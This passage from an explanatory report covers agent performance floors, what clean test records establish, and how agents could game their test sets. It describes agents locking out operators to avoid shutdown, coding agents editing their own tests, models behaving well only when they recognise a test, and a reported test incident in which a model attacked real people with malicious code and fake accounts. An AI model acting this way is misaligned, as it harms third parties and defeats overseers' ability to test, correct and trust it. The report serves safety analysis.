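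This theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Many disasters, such as fatal crashes, violate that assumption because they are irreversible. The theorem further assumes a finite, unchanging environment that the agent fully observes, and an agent that does not choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the conditions on full observation and non-random choice, but notes that if every state looks the same to the agent, its best policy may not depend on the true probabilities, in which case nobody can recover them from its behaviour.

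*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of low regret on every task with one of low average regret, using tasks that amount to bets. Suppose an agent must bet on one of two outcomes and loses 5 per cent of the best achievable success rate. If the better bet wins 90 per cent of the time, the agent chooses the wrong one at most about 6 per cent of the time. If the better bet wins 55 per cent of the time, the agent could be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Low regret therefore requires an agent to make the distinctions that matter most to its tasks, but not those that no task tests, so it may know nothing useful about an environment its designers left out.

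These results all concern regret, and a performance floor may allow a lot of it. A floor of 40 allows a regret of 60 in normal traffic, where Fast scores 100. Cautious meets that floor by doing much the same thing everywhere, and may need no causal model. A wide floor requires a capable agent only when it is also close to the best achievable score in many different environments.

In that case, the demand creates a safety risk. As Richens and Everitt point out, an agent can use a causal model to pursue any objective that depends on the same variables. Training for a high performance floor across many environments therefore favours agents that could also pursue a wrong goal competently. Richens and Everitt also see a benefit, because designers may be able to extract the model from a sufficiently robust agent and inspect it. Their method has so far recovered small models from simulated data.

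An agent may also have to work out which environment it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are not told. Suppose two environments look the same at a junction but require different turns, and any good policy has to pass through that junction. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something that tells them apart. This holds for any agent whose average shortfall in each environment is below 30 points, provided that every good policy is certain to reach the junction, later rewards count in full, and a wrong turn loses at least 60 points. An agent that is good at identifying its environment may also be able to recognise a test, but the theorem does not imply that agents will distinguish tests from real use, because the best action is often the same in both.

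### What a clean test record establishes

Designers usually cannot try every environment, so they test a sample. Suppose a policy fails in a share $p$ of environments. The probability that it passes $n$ independent tests is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this is about 0.049. If a policy passes 300 independently sampled tests, the designers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no more than about 1 per cent. To lower that limit to one in a thousand, they need about 3,000 tests without a failure, and for one in a million, about 3 million. Only a sample that contains every environment can show that a policy meets a strict floor everywhere.

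The bound applies only to the distribution that the designers sampled from. Suppose a policy always fails when the map is wrong, and the map is wrong in 0.5 per cent of environments in that distribution. The policy has a 22 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests. If the company then moves to a city where the map is wrong on 20 per cent of days, the policy will fail on those days.

The samples must also be independent. If the 300 tests are small variations on 10 city maps, and a policy that fails on one version of a map fails on every version of that map, the designers effectively have 10 tests. With 10 passes, they can only bound the failure rate at about 26 per cent.

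Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. If an engineer submits 20 unrelated policies that each fail in 1 per cent of environments, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one passes all 300 tests. The designers should test the winning policy again on new environments. They should do the same after fixing a failure, because the old tests are no longer a random sample for a policy that an engineer has adjusted to pass them.

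An adversary that looks for hard environments can find failures much faster than random sampling. But if it finds none, the formula does not apply, because the adversary did not choose its environments at random. Designers need both methods, and they need the agent to behave in tests as it would elsewhere.

### How an agent could game the set

The formal definition of a floor uses a fixed set of environments $E$. A real system may update its set as it learns, and the agent's choices may influence what the system learns.

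Suppose the van system drops any environment whose probability falls below 0.03, and gives the environment where its map is wrong a probability of 0.05. A survey of the city has an 80 per cent chance of lowering that probability to 0.02 and a 20 per cent chance of raising it to 0.17. The average is still 0.05, as it must be for honest evidence. But if the survey lowers the probability, the system drops that environment and may run Fast. If the survey raises it, the environment stays in the set. A system that prefers Fast can therefore gain from the survey and loses nothing by it, and it can order another if the first doesn't remove the environment.

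The survey is accurate, but it leaves the company unprotected in $0.8 \times 0.02$, or 1.6 per cent, of cases. That is nearly a third of all the cases in which the map is wrong. Designers can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what evidence to collect and when to stop. This kind of gaming is still theoretical.

An agent could also make it impossible for a demanding environment to occur. Sometimes the designers want this, as when the agent repairs the map. But the agent could also stop customers from reporting wrong addresses, or lock out the operator who might shut it down. Such interference would help it meet the floor just as the repair does, unless the designers count interference as a failure. This kind of gaming is theoretical for environments in the outside world, but researchers have observed a small-scale version in software, where coding agents edited the tests they were supposed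 to pass. Designers can guard against it by keeping the original set and requiring the policy to pass in every environment in it, including those the agent has prevented.

The third possibility is that an agent behaves well only in environments it recognises as tests. There is some evidence of this from real systems, but it does not establish the cause.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had asked the company's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses in general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people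 or organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reported no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran simulated versions of the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

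*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reported that newer Claude models attacked less often in these replications and more often said they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

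A simple calculation shows why the attack rate cannot settle this. Let $r$ be the share of tests that a model recognises, $a_1$ its attack rate in those tests, and $a_0$ its attack rate in the others. The researchers observe

$$r\,a_1 + (1-r)\,a_0$$

Suppose an older model recognises 20 per cent of tests, never attacks in those, and attacks in half of the others. Its overall attack rate is 40 per cent. If a newer model recognises 80 per cent of tests and is otherwise identical, its rate is 10 per cent, although it is just as dangerous when it does not suspect a test. A model that still recognises 20 per cent of tests, but attacks in only 12.5 per cent of the others, also has a rate of 10 per cent. The real results are ambiguous in the same way.

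Researchers could compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, but this might not separate the explanations, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention one for reasons that have little to do with its behaviour. AISI had already warned in April 2026 that models may change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation. It also found that when Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage that had begun earlier in a task, its reasoning did not match its actions in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two older models.

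A model that believes it is in a test may also behave worse than it would in real use. Mythos 5, for example, attacked while reasoning that its targets were simulated. But it often attacked even when it could say that the harm would be real, so its stated belief is a poor excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

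Good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model recognises the test. If a model can tell tests from real use, real use is an environment missing from the test set, and 300 results without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate only in environments that resemble tests. It remains uncertain how often newer models recognise tests without mentioning it, whether recognition causes their better behaviour, and how they would act when they believe they aren't being tested.
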